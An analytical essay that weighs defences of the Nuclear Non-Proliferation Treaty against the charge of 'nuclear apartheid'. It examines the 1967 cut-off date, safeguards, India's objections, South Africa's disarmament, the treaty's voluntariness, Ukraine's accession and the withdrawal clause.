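# Defenses of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Against the Charge of Nuclear Apartheid

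## The treaty's two classes of states and the charge of nuclear apartheid

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement on who may have nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970, and nearly every state now belongs to it. Its members fall into two classes. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China are nuclear-weapon states, and the treaty lets them keep their arsenals. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state and promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. Critics say the treaty makes this division lasting and that it is unjust. They call it nuclear apartheid, after the South African system of government that sorted people by race and gave each group different legal rights.

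### What each class promises

The treaty has eleven articles, and Article IX separates the two classes of states. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

| Article | Nuclear-weapon states | Non-nuclear-weapon states |
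| --- | --- | --- |
| I and II | Will not give nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone; will not help a non-nuclear-weapon state to get them | Will not accept, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons; will not seek or receive help in making them |
| III | Will not export nuclear material, or the equipment for making it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless inspections cover the material | The same export rule, and inspections of all nuclear material in their own peaceful activities |
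| IV | Have a right to peaceful nuclear energy; will share equipment, materials and knowledge | The same |
| VI | Will negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | The same |

The five nuclear-weapon states may keep their weapons because Article II, the only article that forbids having them, binds only non-nuclear-weapon states. No article grants the five a right to their weapons. Article I has a similar gap. It forbids the five to transfer a finished weapon to "any recipient whatsoever", but it forbids help with manufacture only when that help goes to non-nuclear-weapon states, so one of the five can lawfully help another build weapons.

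The text does rule out discrimination, twice, and both times the subject is peaceful use. Article IV gives every party an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy "without discrimination". Article V promised the non-nuclear members cheap access to nuclear explosions for civil purposes, on a non-discriminatory basis. (Hardly anyone wants these any more. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* lists the article as effectively obsolete.)

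People often describe the treaty as a bargain in which most states give up the bomb in return for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament. In this account, Article VI is the five nuclear-weapon states' side of the bargain, and the Arms Control Association's summary treats disarmament as their commitment. The article itself binds "each of the Parties", though states without warheads have none to give up. How much it requires, and by when, has long been disputed.

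### Safeguards

Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, uses to check that no one diverts nuclear material to weapons. A state declares what material it holds and where. Inspectors then visit, take measurements, check seals and cameras, and compare what they find with the state's records. If the government can't account for missing plutonium, the agency has grounds for suspicion.

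Article III requires a non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards on all source material (chiefly natural uranium) and all special fissionable material (plutonium and enriched uranium) in every peaceful activity on its territory or under its control anywhere. A state that joins today must open talks with the IAEA by the day it deposits its instrument of accession and have a safeguards agreement in force within eighteen months.

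Article III does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to admit inspectors. The "exclusive purpose" of its safeguards is to verify that a state is keeping its promises under the treaty and not diverting nuclear energy to weapons, and the five never promised to do without nuclear weapons. Plutonium missing from a Brazilian reactor may be evidence of a breach, whereas France breaks no promise under the NPT if it moves plutonium from a reactor to a warhead. All five have since let the IAEA into some of their civilian plants under voluntary agreements, but they choose which plants to offer. The difference in inspection therefore follows from the difference in promises. This will do little to satisfy a critic who objects to the promises themselves, since the non-nuclear members still bear the intrusion.

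A state can come close to a bomb without diverting any of the nuclear material that safeguards track, because it can enrich uranium openly for power reactors. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. Power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to a few per cent and weapons designers want roughly 90 per cent, but the same machines can produce both. Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the IAEA, called this the "Achilles' heel" of the system, according to Anadolu Agency's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. The dispute over weapons has therefore come to include reactor fuel. Some governments want fewer states to enrich uranium, and others reply that Article IV gives them the right to do so.

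### Who belongs

The Arms Control Association counts 190 members of the treaty, or 191 with North Korea. Four states have never joined: India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan. South Sudan became independent only in 2011 and has no nuclear weapons. The other three cannot join as nuclear-weapon states because they missed the 1967 cutoff in Article IX. To join, they would have to dismantle their weapons and open their nuclear material to inspection, as South Africa did when it joined in 1991.

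A member that wants to leave the treaty must give three months' notice. North Korea announced on 10 January 2003 that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It argued that it had already served its notice in 1993, when it declared its withdrawal and then suspended the declaration one day before it took effect. The Arms Control Association reports no definitive legal opinion on whether the withdrawal was valid. Anadolu Agency still gave the number of members as 191 in 2026.

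Iran remains a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. In October 2026, Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* confirmed Iran's membership while reporting an Iranian legislator's announcement that parliament would consider withdrawing.

Besides the five nuclear-weapon states, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons, making nine nuclear-armed states in all. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute count of 12,241 warheads among the nine in January 2025, 90 per cent of them held by the United States and Russia.

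### Where the charge comes from

India made this complaint before the treaty existed. From 1962, a conference in Geneva called the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament worked on arms control, and India wanted much more from it than a ban on new nuclear powers. According to *NPT@50*, a study from the Indian defence institute IDSA, India sought a single agreement that could also cover nuclear tests, the production of fissile material, delivery systems and existing stockpiles. As China's first test approached in 1964, the Indian delegate, V. C. Trivedi, turned to urging the conference to stop proliferation itself through a disarmament treaty.

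By 1967 Trivedi was objecting to the idea of a bargain itself. According to records of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, he argued that the real way to prevent proliferation was to end the production of fissile material for weapons in all countries. "Nobody wants any compensation", he told the delegates. If the wrong lies in having two sets of rules, giving reactors or fuel to the states under the stricter set will not correct it, however much they receive.

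The government in Delhi took a similar position at home. In March 1967, the foreign minister said that India would judge any draft by the principles of General Assembly Resolution 2028, which had asked for a treaty with an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers (Parliament of India, 1967). In April 1968, P. N. Haksar, a senior aide to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, wrote her a top-secret note, *instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Haksar, 1968). The note began from India's own interests, though it also recalled that India had refused to sign the peace treaty with Japan because it was "unequal and discriminatory". India declined to sign the NPT that year.

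The best-known statement of the charge came thirty years later. India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998, and that autumn Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*. His article was titled *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, a phrase The Christian Science Monitor's *Dispel South Asia's Nuclear Cloud* had used in February about American sanctions on Pakistan's nuclear programme. Singh (1998) objected to a regime that "arbitrarily divided nuclear haves from have-nots" and to the decision in 1995 to extend the NPT without limit. Just before he wrote of "a sort of international nuclear apartheid", he listed the places where states had a nuclear power's protection. These were Europe, the former Soviet Union, the Americas, Japan, South Korea and Australasia. China had its own weapons, which left only Africa and southern Asia unprotected.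 The privileged class in that passage is therefore much larger than the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, since it includes dozens of states that have no bomb but are protected by a state that does.

Singh was making a case for his own government, and the charge suited it. He offered two remedies, disarmament for everyone or "equal security" for everyone, and India had just taken the second for itself by testing nuclear weapons. Not all sceptics of the Indian bomb accepted the argument. A critic of the tests, writing in Himal Southasian, listed "nuclear apartheid" among the principled arguments that the bomb's apologists used, and thought these had nothing to do with the real reasons for testing. The critic also held that India had been militarily safer before May 1998 than a decade earlier. These objections concern India's motives, and a state with selfish reasons for calling the treaty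 unfair could still be right.

Iran used the phrase "nuclear apartheid" in the dispute over nuclear fuel. On 3 December 2010 the IAEA's governing board approved a fuel bank, a reserve of low-enriched uranium under the agency's control that states could draw on instead of enriching their own. Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* gives the vote as 28 in favour and none against, with six abstentions and Pakistan absent. Ali Asghar Soltanieh, Iran's ambassador to the agency, called the plan a "monopolization of technology and science and nuclear apartheid". The IAEA maintained that the bank took away no state's right to produce fuel. Iran's objection seems to have had limits. The Hindu reported around the same time that Iran's foreign minister supported a fuel bank, provided that a principal branch was in Iran.

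### Five claims inside the charge

The charge contains at least five claims, and Trivedi, Singh and Soltanieh did not all make the same ones. A reply to one claim can leave the others unanswered.

One objection is that the line between the two classes is arbitrary. Under the treaty, a state that tested a nuclear device in 1966 is permanently a nuclear-weapon state, while India can never become one because it first tested in 1974. Defenders answer that the cutoff date merely reflects which states already had the bomb when the treaty was drawn up.

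Critics also say that the powerful imposed the status on everyone else. The draft debated in Geneva in the autumn of 1967 came from the United States and the Soviet Union, as Trivedi told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, and Singh described the 1995 extension as forced on the international community. Defenders reply that states join by choice and may leave, and that nearly all of them have chosen to join.

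The treaty also requires non-nuclear-weapon states to forgo nuclear weapons and admit inspectors, but requires neither of the five nuclear-weapon states. Defenders point out that the non-nuclear-weapon states get safety in return from neighbours who have made the same promise and, in some cases, the protection of a nuclear-armed ally.

The complaint that the treaty makes this inequality permanent rests mainly on its members' decision in 1995, at the end of its original twenty-five-year term, to extend it indefinitely. Singh argues that this legitimised the existing arsenals "in perpetuity". Defenders reply that the inequality is temporary, because Article VI requires the five nuclear-weapon states to negotiate towards giving up their weapons.

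The last claim is that treating states unequally is wrong in itself, and would be wrong even if the date were well chosen, every member had joined gladly, the benefits were generous and disarmament were on its way. The direct defence is that preventing a nuclear catastrophe matters more than treating states alike.

### Fair procedure, fair outcome and sovereign equality

These claims draw on two ideas of fairness. Procedural fairness concerns how people arrive at a rule, including who had a say, who agreed, and who can change it later. Substantive fairness concerns what the rule leaves each of them with. If two hikers toss a coin for their only coat, the procedure is fair, but the outcome leaves one of them cold. If a parent divides an estate equally among the children without consulting them, the outcome is fair, but the procedure may not be.

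The claim of imposition concerns procedure, the claim about burdens concerns outcome, and the claim of permanence concerns both, since it involves how long an unequal outcome lasts and who has the power to end it. Any party may propose an amendment, and a simple majority of the parties was enough to settle the treaty's extension in 1995. But under Article VIII, no amendment passes without the votes of all five nuclear-weapon states and of every other party then sitting on the IAEA's board. A non-nuclear-weapon state could therefore have joined freely and still be unable to change the terms if one of the five objects.

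The claim that unequal treatment is wrong in itself is usually based on sovereign equality, a founding principle of the United Nations set out in Article 2 of its Charter. In the narrow legal sense, sovereign equality means that no state has authority over another and that all have the same capacity to hold rights and to take on obligations by consent. It does not mean that states have equal power or that every treaty must give them identical duties. A state that agrees to a worse deal than its neighbour's is still exercising its sovereignty. The NPT mentions sovereignty once, in its withdrawal clause.

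Singh's argument needs a stronger sense of equality. He wrote that India had always held all nations' security interests to be "equal and legitimate", and concluded that if nuclear weapons protect the five, no one can explain why they should not protect India. On that reading, equality covers the means of self-defence as well as legal standing, and a state's signature on a treaty does not settle whether the terms respect that equality. International law has never guaranteed equality in this broader sense. The UN Charter itself gives permanent Security Council seats and a veto to the same five states that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons.

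## Whether the 1967 cut-off date is arbitrary

Jaswant Singh's complaint that the NPT divides states "arbitrarily" concerns the cut-off date in Article IX(3), which appears among the rules on signature and ratification. To qualify as a nuclear-weapon state, a country must have exploded a device before 1967, not just built one. Shaker (2016), an Egyptian diplomat who attended the talks, points out that a country that had tested in secret before 1967 could announce the test later and claim the status, though none has tried.

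### Recording a division that already existed

Defenders say the two classes of states existed before the treaty. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Sixteenth Meeting* (1967) contains an early version of this argument, from the Czechoslovak delegate, Winkler. He said nuclear weapons could spread if a state that had them handed them over or if a state without them made its own. He argued that stopping each required a different promise, so the differing duties reflected "the actual situation in the world". Winkler agreed that the existence of nuclear weapons was the main evil, and wanted to deal with it separately.

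Trivedi replied for India at the same meeting. He said that many peoples would never accept being told to face facts while other countries went on developing nuclear weapons. He parodied the message to a country like his own: your aggressive neighbours have armed, you were more advanced than they were but you have been good, so never mind. Trivedi did not dispute who had the bomb, but he denied that this settled who should be allowed to keep it.

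He was right on that point. Shaker writes that the distinction between nuclear and non-nuclear states was only de facto before the NPT, and that the treaty made it de jure. Sweden had been legally free to build a bomb and gave up that freedom by joining, while Britain joined and kept its weapons. The legal distinction also has other consequences, such as the five states' veto over amendments. Shaker adds that under US law, a country outside the definition could not qualify for American help with weapon design, although only Britain had ever received such help.

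People who write about the treaty often describe it as permitting five states to have nuclear weapons. Hood (2026), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, treats as central to the treaty the idea that only these five can possess them. The *Overview of the Nuclear Disarmament Resource Collection* by NTI, an American non-profit group, describes the five as exempt from a ban. France, which stood to benefit, told a conference that the draft "sanctions the supremacy of some countries", according to New Left Review's *Aims, Limitations and Achievements*. The defence therefore has to be narrower than it first sounds, because although the treaty armed nobody, it gave legal form to an existing advantage.

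### Why a freeze needs a date

A treaty against new nuclear powers has to define which powers are new. According to Shaker, the American draft of August 1965 defined a nuclear state by its independent power to use nuclear weapons as of a certain date, but left the date blank. The Soviet draft a month later referred only to parties "possessing" nuclear weapons. Britain objected that a government could then delay ratifying until it had built a bomb. A country that only had custody of an ally's warheads might also have counted as possessing them. Timerbaev (1999), in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*, gives a similar reason for the clause finally adopted, which is that without it, a state that acquired nuclear weapons after the treaty took effect might have been reclassified as a nuclear state.

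The two superpowers filled in the cut-off date on 24 August 1967. The US State Department's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (1967), which Washington sent to its embassies to pass on to other governments, said the clause was meant to prevent any increase in the number of nuclear-weapon states. It justified the date by citing the UN General Assembly's *Renunciation by States of actions hampering the conclusion of an agreement* (1966), a resolution from late 1966 that asked all states to do nothing that would help nuclear weapons spread while the treaty was unfinished. The resolution passed by 110 votes to one, with one abstention. Its sponsors came from both Cold War blocs and included Denmark, Italy, Norway and Poland, none of which had nuclear weapons.

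Governments' vote for a pause is decent evidence that they had fair warning, but it does little to show that they approved of the cut-off date, since they had not voted to give five states a separate legal status.

The superpowers proposed the cut-off date almost eight months after it had passed. A future date would have given any government close to a bomb a deadline to beat, though choosing a past one may look underhanded.

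The exact day made no difference to the result. Going by first known tests, other cut-offs would have produced these lists:

| Cut-off on 1 January of | States that had exploded a device |
| --- | --- |
| 1946 | United States |
| 1950 | United States, Soviet Union |
| 1953 | The same two and the United Kingdom |
| 1961 | The same three and France |
| 1965 | The same four and China |
| 1975 | The same five and India |

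Any cut-off date between China's first test in October 1964 and India's in May 1974 would give the same five nuclear-weapon states. How long diplomats took to reach an agreement affected the list much more than the exact date did. Trivedi reminded the committee that attempts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons went back to 1946, when only one country had the bomb. If those attempts had succeeded in 1958, France and China would probably be non-nuclear-weapon states today.

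The choice of a nuclear test as the criterion also mattered. Shaker cites an argument from early 1967 that a government's decision to build or possess a nuclear explosive was a better marker. But a government can keep such a decision secret for years, while an explosion is hard to hide. Israel, for example, is widely thought to have assembled its first devices around the war of June 1967 and has never acknowledged a test. Under a possession rule with a slightly later cut-off date, it could have claimed a place among the five recognized nuclear-weapon states.

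### Who falls on each side

China is the best evidence that the cut-off does not follow race, wealth or alliance. In 1967 it was poor, communist and on bad terms with both Washington and Moscow. The government in Taiwan, an American ally, still held China's seat at the United Nations, including its permanent place on the Security Council, and the United States recognised it, not Beijing, as the government of China. Yet the treaty's definition gave nuclear status to the government in Beijing, and Taiwan ratified the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

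West Germany, Japan, Italy, Sweden and Switzerland are all on the non-nuclear side of the cut-off. All five were rich industrial countries, the first three were American allies, and Sweden had run a weapons research programme. Some countries in this position were reluctant to give up the option of building nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* reports that West Germany was still undecided months after the talks ended, and that Australian atomic energy officials were confident that they could build a weapon "on short notice".

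US allies also complained of discrimination. According to a US State Department history of the negotiations, the West German and Italian ambassadors at NATO called the Soviet proposal on inspections discriminatory in September 1967. Canada had raised the same objection and offered to reconsider if the United States and Britain accepted safeguards on their own peaceful activities. These complaints concerned inspections, not the cut-off date, but they show that the burdens also fell on the superpowers' allies.

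A neutral criterion can still have unequal effects. To explode a device by the end of 1966, a state needed physicists, a source of plutonium or enriched uranium, and a lot of money. Most of Africa was under colonial rule when the first four nuclear powers carried out their first tests, and France's took place in Algeria, which it then governed. Colonial history therefore affected which states could meet the criterion, even if nobody chose the criterion for that reason. But it can't explain why the treaty classes Switzerland, like Nigeria, as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

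### A status no one can earn or lose

According to Shaker, a state that tested after the deadline and then joined the treaty would count as a non-nuclear-weapon state despite having nuclear weapons, and Article II would forbid it to make more. Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the US arms control agency, confirmed to the Senate that the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state excluded such states. The state would need a treaty amendment to change its status, and any of the five nuclear-weapon states could block one. Shaker thought it far-fetched that a state would join on these terms, and India has not joined.

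Defenders have a good answer to the complaint that no new state can gain nuclear-weapon status, since the treaty would encourage tests if a test were enough to gain it. They have more trouble explaining why no state can lose that status. If Britain scrapped its last warhead, it would still be a nuclear-weapon state, and Article II would still not forbid it to build another. The case for a fixed date doesn't explain why the treaty has no clause moving disarmed states into the non-nuclear class, because such a clause would not encourage anyone to build a bomb.

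The cut-off date also favours the states that armed first. Alva Myrdal, the Swedish delegate, distinguished four groups: the superpowers, the lesser nuclear powers, the states that could build a bomb and the states that could not. She doubted that one treaty could cover such different situations. India also objected to the word "non-nuclear", which it thought inaccurate for countries that had large civilian nuclear programmes but had chosen not to arm. The Americans changed the label to "non-nuclear-weapon state" but kept the two classes.

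A defender can answer that no treaty available in 1967 would have disarmed China or France, so the realistic alternative to five nuclear powers was more than five. That is a reason to tolerate the five powers' head start, though it does not mean that they earned it.

India has the strongest grievance. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a device that it called peaceful, though the treaty makes no exception for peaceful explosives. China, its rival and neighbour, had tested less than ten years before. India's test prompted supplier states to act on export controls, according to the *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Three* (2020) from VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna. Shaker notes that the suppliers' group that emerged in February 1975 created another division, between suppliers and recipients of nuclear technology. India later built an arsenal, but Outlook India's *Inbuilt Bias* points out that the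 treaty's members could recognise it as a nuclear-weapon state only by amending the 1967 date.

India could have joined in 1968 with no weapons to dismantle. IDSA concludes from Indian papers of that year that the government refused to join partly because it wanted to keep the nuclear option open, so the date did not take India by surprise. India can still object, correctly, that the treaty recognizes China and not India as a nuclear-weapon state, for a reason unrelated to how either had behaved or what threats it faced. The defenders' best reply is that moving the date for India would set a precedent. Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could ask for the same, and other governments might conclude that a state that tests and waits will eventually gain recognition.

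### South Africa's bombs

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. Its white-minority government made six devices and exploded none. It then dismantled them and acceded to the NPT in July 1991 (1990 according to Timerbaev). President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme in March 1993, and IAEA inspectors checked the account against the country's records and materials.

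South Africa's case helps the defence. Its apartheid government received no special treatment under the cut-off rule and joined on the same terms that India would face. A late nuclear power can therefore join, at least if it no longer wants its weapons.

It is less clear that India could reasonably do the same. By 1991 the war on South Africa's northern border was over and none of its neighbours had the bomb, whereas India has two nuclear-armed neighbours. South Africa's case also shows the flaw in the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state. South Africa disarmed and became a non-nuclear-weapon state, but Britain could disarm just as completely and keep its old status. Some people have suspected that de Klerk's government did not want a black majority government to inherit the bomb. If so, race played a part in South Africa's disarmament through the government's motives, not through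 Article IX.

### How far the comparison with apartheid holds

The Population Registration Act of 1950 sorted South Africans into racial classes that determined where they could live, what work they could do and whether they could vote. The NPT has a similar formal structure. It sets up legal classes based on something a member cannot change, places heavier duties on the lower class, and gives the upper class a veto over changes to the rules. The treaty is more rigid in one respect. South African officials could reclassify people, and in some years reclassified hundreds, but nobody can reclassify India without amending the treaty.

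It is not a sufficient defence to say that the treaty only recorded an existing fact, because apartheid's defenders also claimed that they were only recognising existing differences. The fact has to be relevant to the rule's purpose. Whether a state already has the bomb is relevant to stopping other states from getting it, whereas a person's race was never relevant to whether they should vote or own land.

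Most of what made apartheid monstrous has no counterpart in the NPT. The treaty classifies states, and Switzerland's non-nuclear status takes no civil rights from Swiss citizens. The five nuclear-weapon states do not govern the other members, whereas white South Africans governed the black majority, took its land and jailed people who resisted. Apartheid controlled marriage, schooling and movement. The treaty restricts one kind of weapon and imposes inspections to enforce the restriction. States also sign the NPT, though how freely is open to dispute, while black South Africans never agreed to apartheid. A 1973 UN convention defines apartheid by the domination of one racial group over another, and Article IX does not fit that definition. The comparison is accurate in that the treaty creates a closed upper class with legal privileges, but it misleads when it implies racial rule.

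## The argument that membership is voluntary

Defenders of the NPT think that consent answers much of the charge, because every non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty, unlike black South Africans under apartheid, formally accepted its status. A treaty binds only the states that agree to it. Each member ratified or acceded to the NPT under its own constitutional procedures, and Article X allows members to leave on three months' notice.

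Miller, Al-Assad and colleagues, in *Nuclear Collisions*, quote a strong version of the premise from the legal scholar Michael Glennon. He wrote that the international legal system cannot make a state subscribe to a rule, judge it under the rule or enforce the rule against it unless the state has consented. (This needs some stretching to fit the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions on a state that objects to them. The state did at least agree to the UN Charter.)

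### What the law counts as coercion

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the general rules (FCDO 1980). Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. Under Article 51, an ambassador's signature has no legal effect if another government obtained it by threatening to harm him. Under Article 52, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force against a country in violation of the UN Charter.

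The omission of economic pressure from Article 52 was deliberate. According to the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971), which includes a State Department account of the negotiations, nineteen states proposed defining force to include "economic or political pressure" but withdrew the proposal after strong opposition from the United States and others. The delegates settled for a separate statement, the United Nations Conference on the Law of Treaties' *Declaration on the Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion*, which condemned pressure "in any form" on a state to conclude a treaty. The declaration is part of the conference's Final Act, not the Convention, so a state is still bound by a treaty it signs under economic pressure.

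The conference met in the spring of 1968 and again in the spring of 1969, and the NPT opened for signature in between. Many governments were therefore deciding whether to sign it while their lawyers argued over what would count as forcing them. The American delegation said it wanted to guard against spurious claims of invalidity. This worry was reasonable, because poor states negotiate many loans and trade agreements under economic pressure, and a broad rule would have let them disown those agreements.

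The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not apply to treaties older than itself, but customary law also prohibits treaties imposed by force, and the NPT clearly complies with that rule. India, Israel and Pakistan have stayed out for more than half a century, and nobody has gone to war to make them join. When the United States pressured allies such as West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, it threatened to withdraw support, not to invade.

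An agreement can be legally valid and still do little to justify its terms. If a man sells his house for a tenth of its value to pay for his child's operation, the sale is binding, but his signature doesn't prove that the price was fair. Consent justifies a burden only if the party accepting it has an acceptable alternative and enough information to understand it. If the burden has no end date, that party must also be able to leave in practice.

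### Whether states could afford to stay out

In *Ruling the World*, the political scientist Lloyd Gruber explains how staying out can become a worse option without anyone making a threat. He calls the mechanism "go-it-alone power". Suppose some villagers cross a river by ferry until a nearby town builds a toll bridge for its own traffic. The ferry loses most of its customers and closes. The villagers now pay the toll willingly, since they otherwise couldn't cross. They would still rather have the ferry back, and the town would have built the bridge without them.

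The usual theory of cooperation assumes that a state joins because it prefers membership to the original situation. Gruber (1999), in *Rationalist Approaches to International Cooperation*, argues that the original situation may have disappeared once other states have gone ahead, in which case joining shows only that the state prefers membership to being left out. It may still have preferred the original situation to membership, so that it joins by choice and ends up worse off than it began. Gruber argues that such states may fully expect this loss.

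Gruber's examples are mostly economic. In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* (1999), he argues that Mexico and Canada joined the North American free-trade agreement without being bullied, although both governments intensely disliked the agreement. Rosecrance, reviewing Gruber's book in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credits him with new insights into why states join institutions but disputes his account of why institutions have grown in number and strength.

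The NPT changed the position of states outside it. Article III's ban on nuclear exports without safeguards also covers sales to non-members. The treaty imposes no duties on India, as Article 34 of the Vienna Convention requires, but it binds most of India's potential suppliers.

Suppliers later demanded more. The United States had agreed in 1963 to fuel two Indian reactors at Tarapur, but a 1978 American law required most importers to accept safeguards inspections of all their nuclear activities. India refused, the United States stopped supplying the fuel, and France took over. In 1992 the main supplier states jointly adopted a similar requirement for new sales. After that, a state that wanted to buy a reactor from them gained little by staying outside the treaty except the legal freedom to decide later to build weapons.

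Whether this was unfair pressure depends on what the customer could already count on. A supplier that declines to sell a new reactor leaves the customer no worse off, but one that cancels promised fuel takes away something the customer had relied on. Tarapur looks more like the second case. Miller and colleagues also report bitter resentment of export controls among member states that thought joining had secured their access to the technology.

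Gruber's argument fits the treaty's central promise less well. Powerful states have go-it-alone power only if they would gain even when others stay out. Washington and Moscow would have gained little from a non-proliferation pact that West Germany, Japan and Sweden had refused to join. States that could have built a bomb therefore had some leverage, and they got an initial term of twenty-five years in place of the indefinite one in the superpowers' 1967 draft. States with no prospect of a bomb had less leverage, though they also gave up less by joining.

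It is also unclear whether the situation of 1968 would have lasted without a treaty. Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, treats proliferation as many prisoner's dilemmas between local rivals. In each one, a rival does better by arming whatever the other does, yet both are worse off if both arm than if neither does. Verdier argues that the superpowers could respond with a mix of threats and bribes. Such pressure can leave both rivals better off, and a government might even welcome it if its rival came under the same pressure. India could not expect China to come under that pressure, because the treaty exempted China.

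### Ukraine's accession in 1994

Nye (2022) recounts that when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine inherited what had once been the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. Its bargaining position was weaker than the arsenal's size suggests. Moscow kept the launch codes, and Ukraine's economy was collapsing while it depended on Russian fuel and hoped for Western aid. Washington and Moscow both wanted the warheads in Russia. Ukraine also could not join the NPT as a nuclear-weapon state, because Russia had taken over the Soviet Union's status.

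Ukraine joined the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state in December 1994. On the same day it signed the Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States gave "assurances" that they would respect its sovereignty and borders. These three governments are also the NPT's depositaries, which hold its members' ratification papers. Russia broke its promise when it annexed Crimea in 2014, and again when it launched its full-scale invasion in 2022.

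Nobody forced Ukraine to accede in the sense of Article 52, so its accession is legally valid. Ukraine could have kept the weapons, but this was a bad alternative because it would have had to build its own command system and maintain ageing warheads while losing the foreign help it needed most. In return for giving them up, it received reactor fuel and money for dismantling, among other things. It had asked for binding guarantees and knew that it was getting something weaker.

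Russia's breach of the Budapest Memorandum does not release Ukraine from its duties under the NPT, because the two are separate agreements. In private law, by contrast, a party can often cancel an exchange if the other side fails to deliver. However, in its accession law of November 1994, the Ukrainian parliament declared that it would regard the use of force against Ukraine by a nuclear-weapon state as an extraordinary event of the kind that Article X requires for withdrawal.

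Ukraine has nevertheless stayed in the treaty. Leaving would not bring back the warheads, and Ukraine could lose the support of the governments that arm it. Nye thinks it is too simple to say that Ukraine would have remained safe if it had kept the warheads. He may be right, but Ukraine disarmed partly in return for a promise, and one of the three states that made the promise invaded it. Ukraine still has a grievance over that, even though it joined the treaty in 1994.

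### What governments knew when they joined

States that joined the NPT knew fairly well what they were agreeing to. The text is short, delegates debated the drafts in Geneva for years, and the inequality is obvious to anyone who reads the treaty. States could also foresee the possibility of the 1995 extension, because Article X(2) had always allowed a majority of parties to extend the treaty indefinitely.

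Governments joining the treaty knew its terms better than they knew how others would interpret and apply them. Miller and colleagues describe a long disagreement over the treaty's purpose. Many Western specialists think it exists mainly to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, while many non-nuclear members consider disarmament and access to peaceful technology equally important. A government that held the second view might have joined expecting help with enrichment, then found that suppliers wanted to restrict it. In 2004, for example, President George W. Bush proposed barring enrichment in non-nuclear-weapon states that did not already have a plant.

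The Vienna Convention gives a disappointed member little help. A state may plead error under Article 48, but only about a fact or situation that it assumed to exist when it joined. A wrong guess about how others would behave decades later hardly qualifies. Article 62 allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change and it radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. Under Article 45, a state that learns of such a problem and carries on as before can lose the right to raise it, so years of membership, even grudging membership, count against it.

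Defenders can fairly say that members got the text they agreed to. Critics complain that the text was vague on important points. This vagueness was probably part of why so many governments could sign.

### How usable the exit is

Article X lets a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests at risk. It must notify the other members and the Security Council and describe those events. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), who helped negotiate the NPT for opposite superpowers, trace this wording in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground. The 1963 wording was a compromise. Britain and the United States wanted to list specific grounds for leaving, such as another party's violation, while the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, held that any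 country could drop obligations that had become contrary to its supreme interests.

The NPT's drafters added a duty for withdrawing states to notify the Security Council and give their reasons. Egypt agreed that withdrawal should not be entirely at a state's discretion. Brazil wanted more grounds for leaving and questioned why the Council should be involved in withdrawals from a treaty, but it found little support.

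The two negotiators conclude that other members and the Security Council may judge whether a state's reasons for withdrawing are good enough. At the 2005 review conference the United States called withdrawal a "sovereign right", which they consider inconsistent with its position in the original talks. The wording of Article X partly supports the Americans, since it is the withdrawing state that "decides". The Council's power to intervene comes from the UN Charter, which lets it act against threats to peace. Any of the five nuclear-weapon states could leave the NPT and veto the Council's response.

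North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal. In January 2003 it gave one day's notice, relying on the notice it had suspended in 1993 and therefore on the reasons it gave then. Those reasons were a joint exercise by American and South Korean forces and the alleged bias of IAEA inspectors, who had asked to see sites that North Korea had not declared. Bunn and Timerbaev find both inadequate. Such exercises were routine, and the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. They add that the dispute over whether North Korea gave the required three months' notice matters less with time, because far more than three months have passed since 2003.

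On 12 February 2003, the IAEA's governing board declared North Korea in further breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council and the General Assembly, according to the *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011). But the Council took no action until North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. Ford, a former American official responsible for non-proliferation, blames China for the delay in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*. Ford also describes how NPT conferences avoided ruling on whether North Korea was still a member. Officials kept its nameplate behind the chair's desk instead of displaying it or throwing it away.

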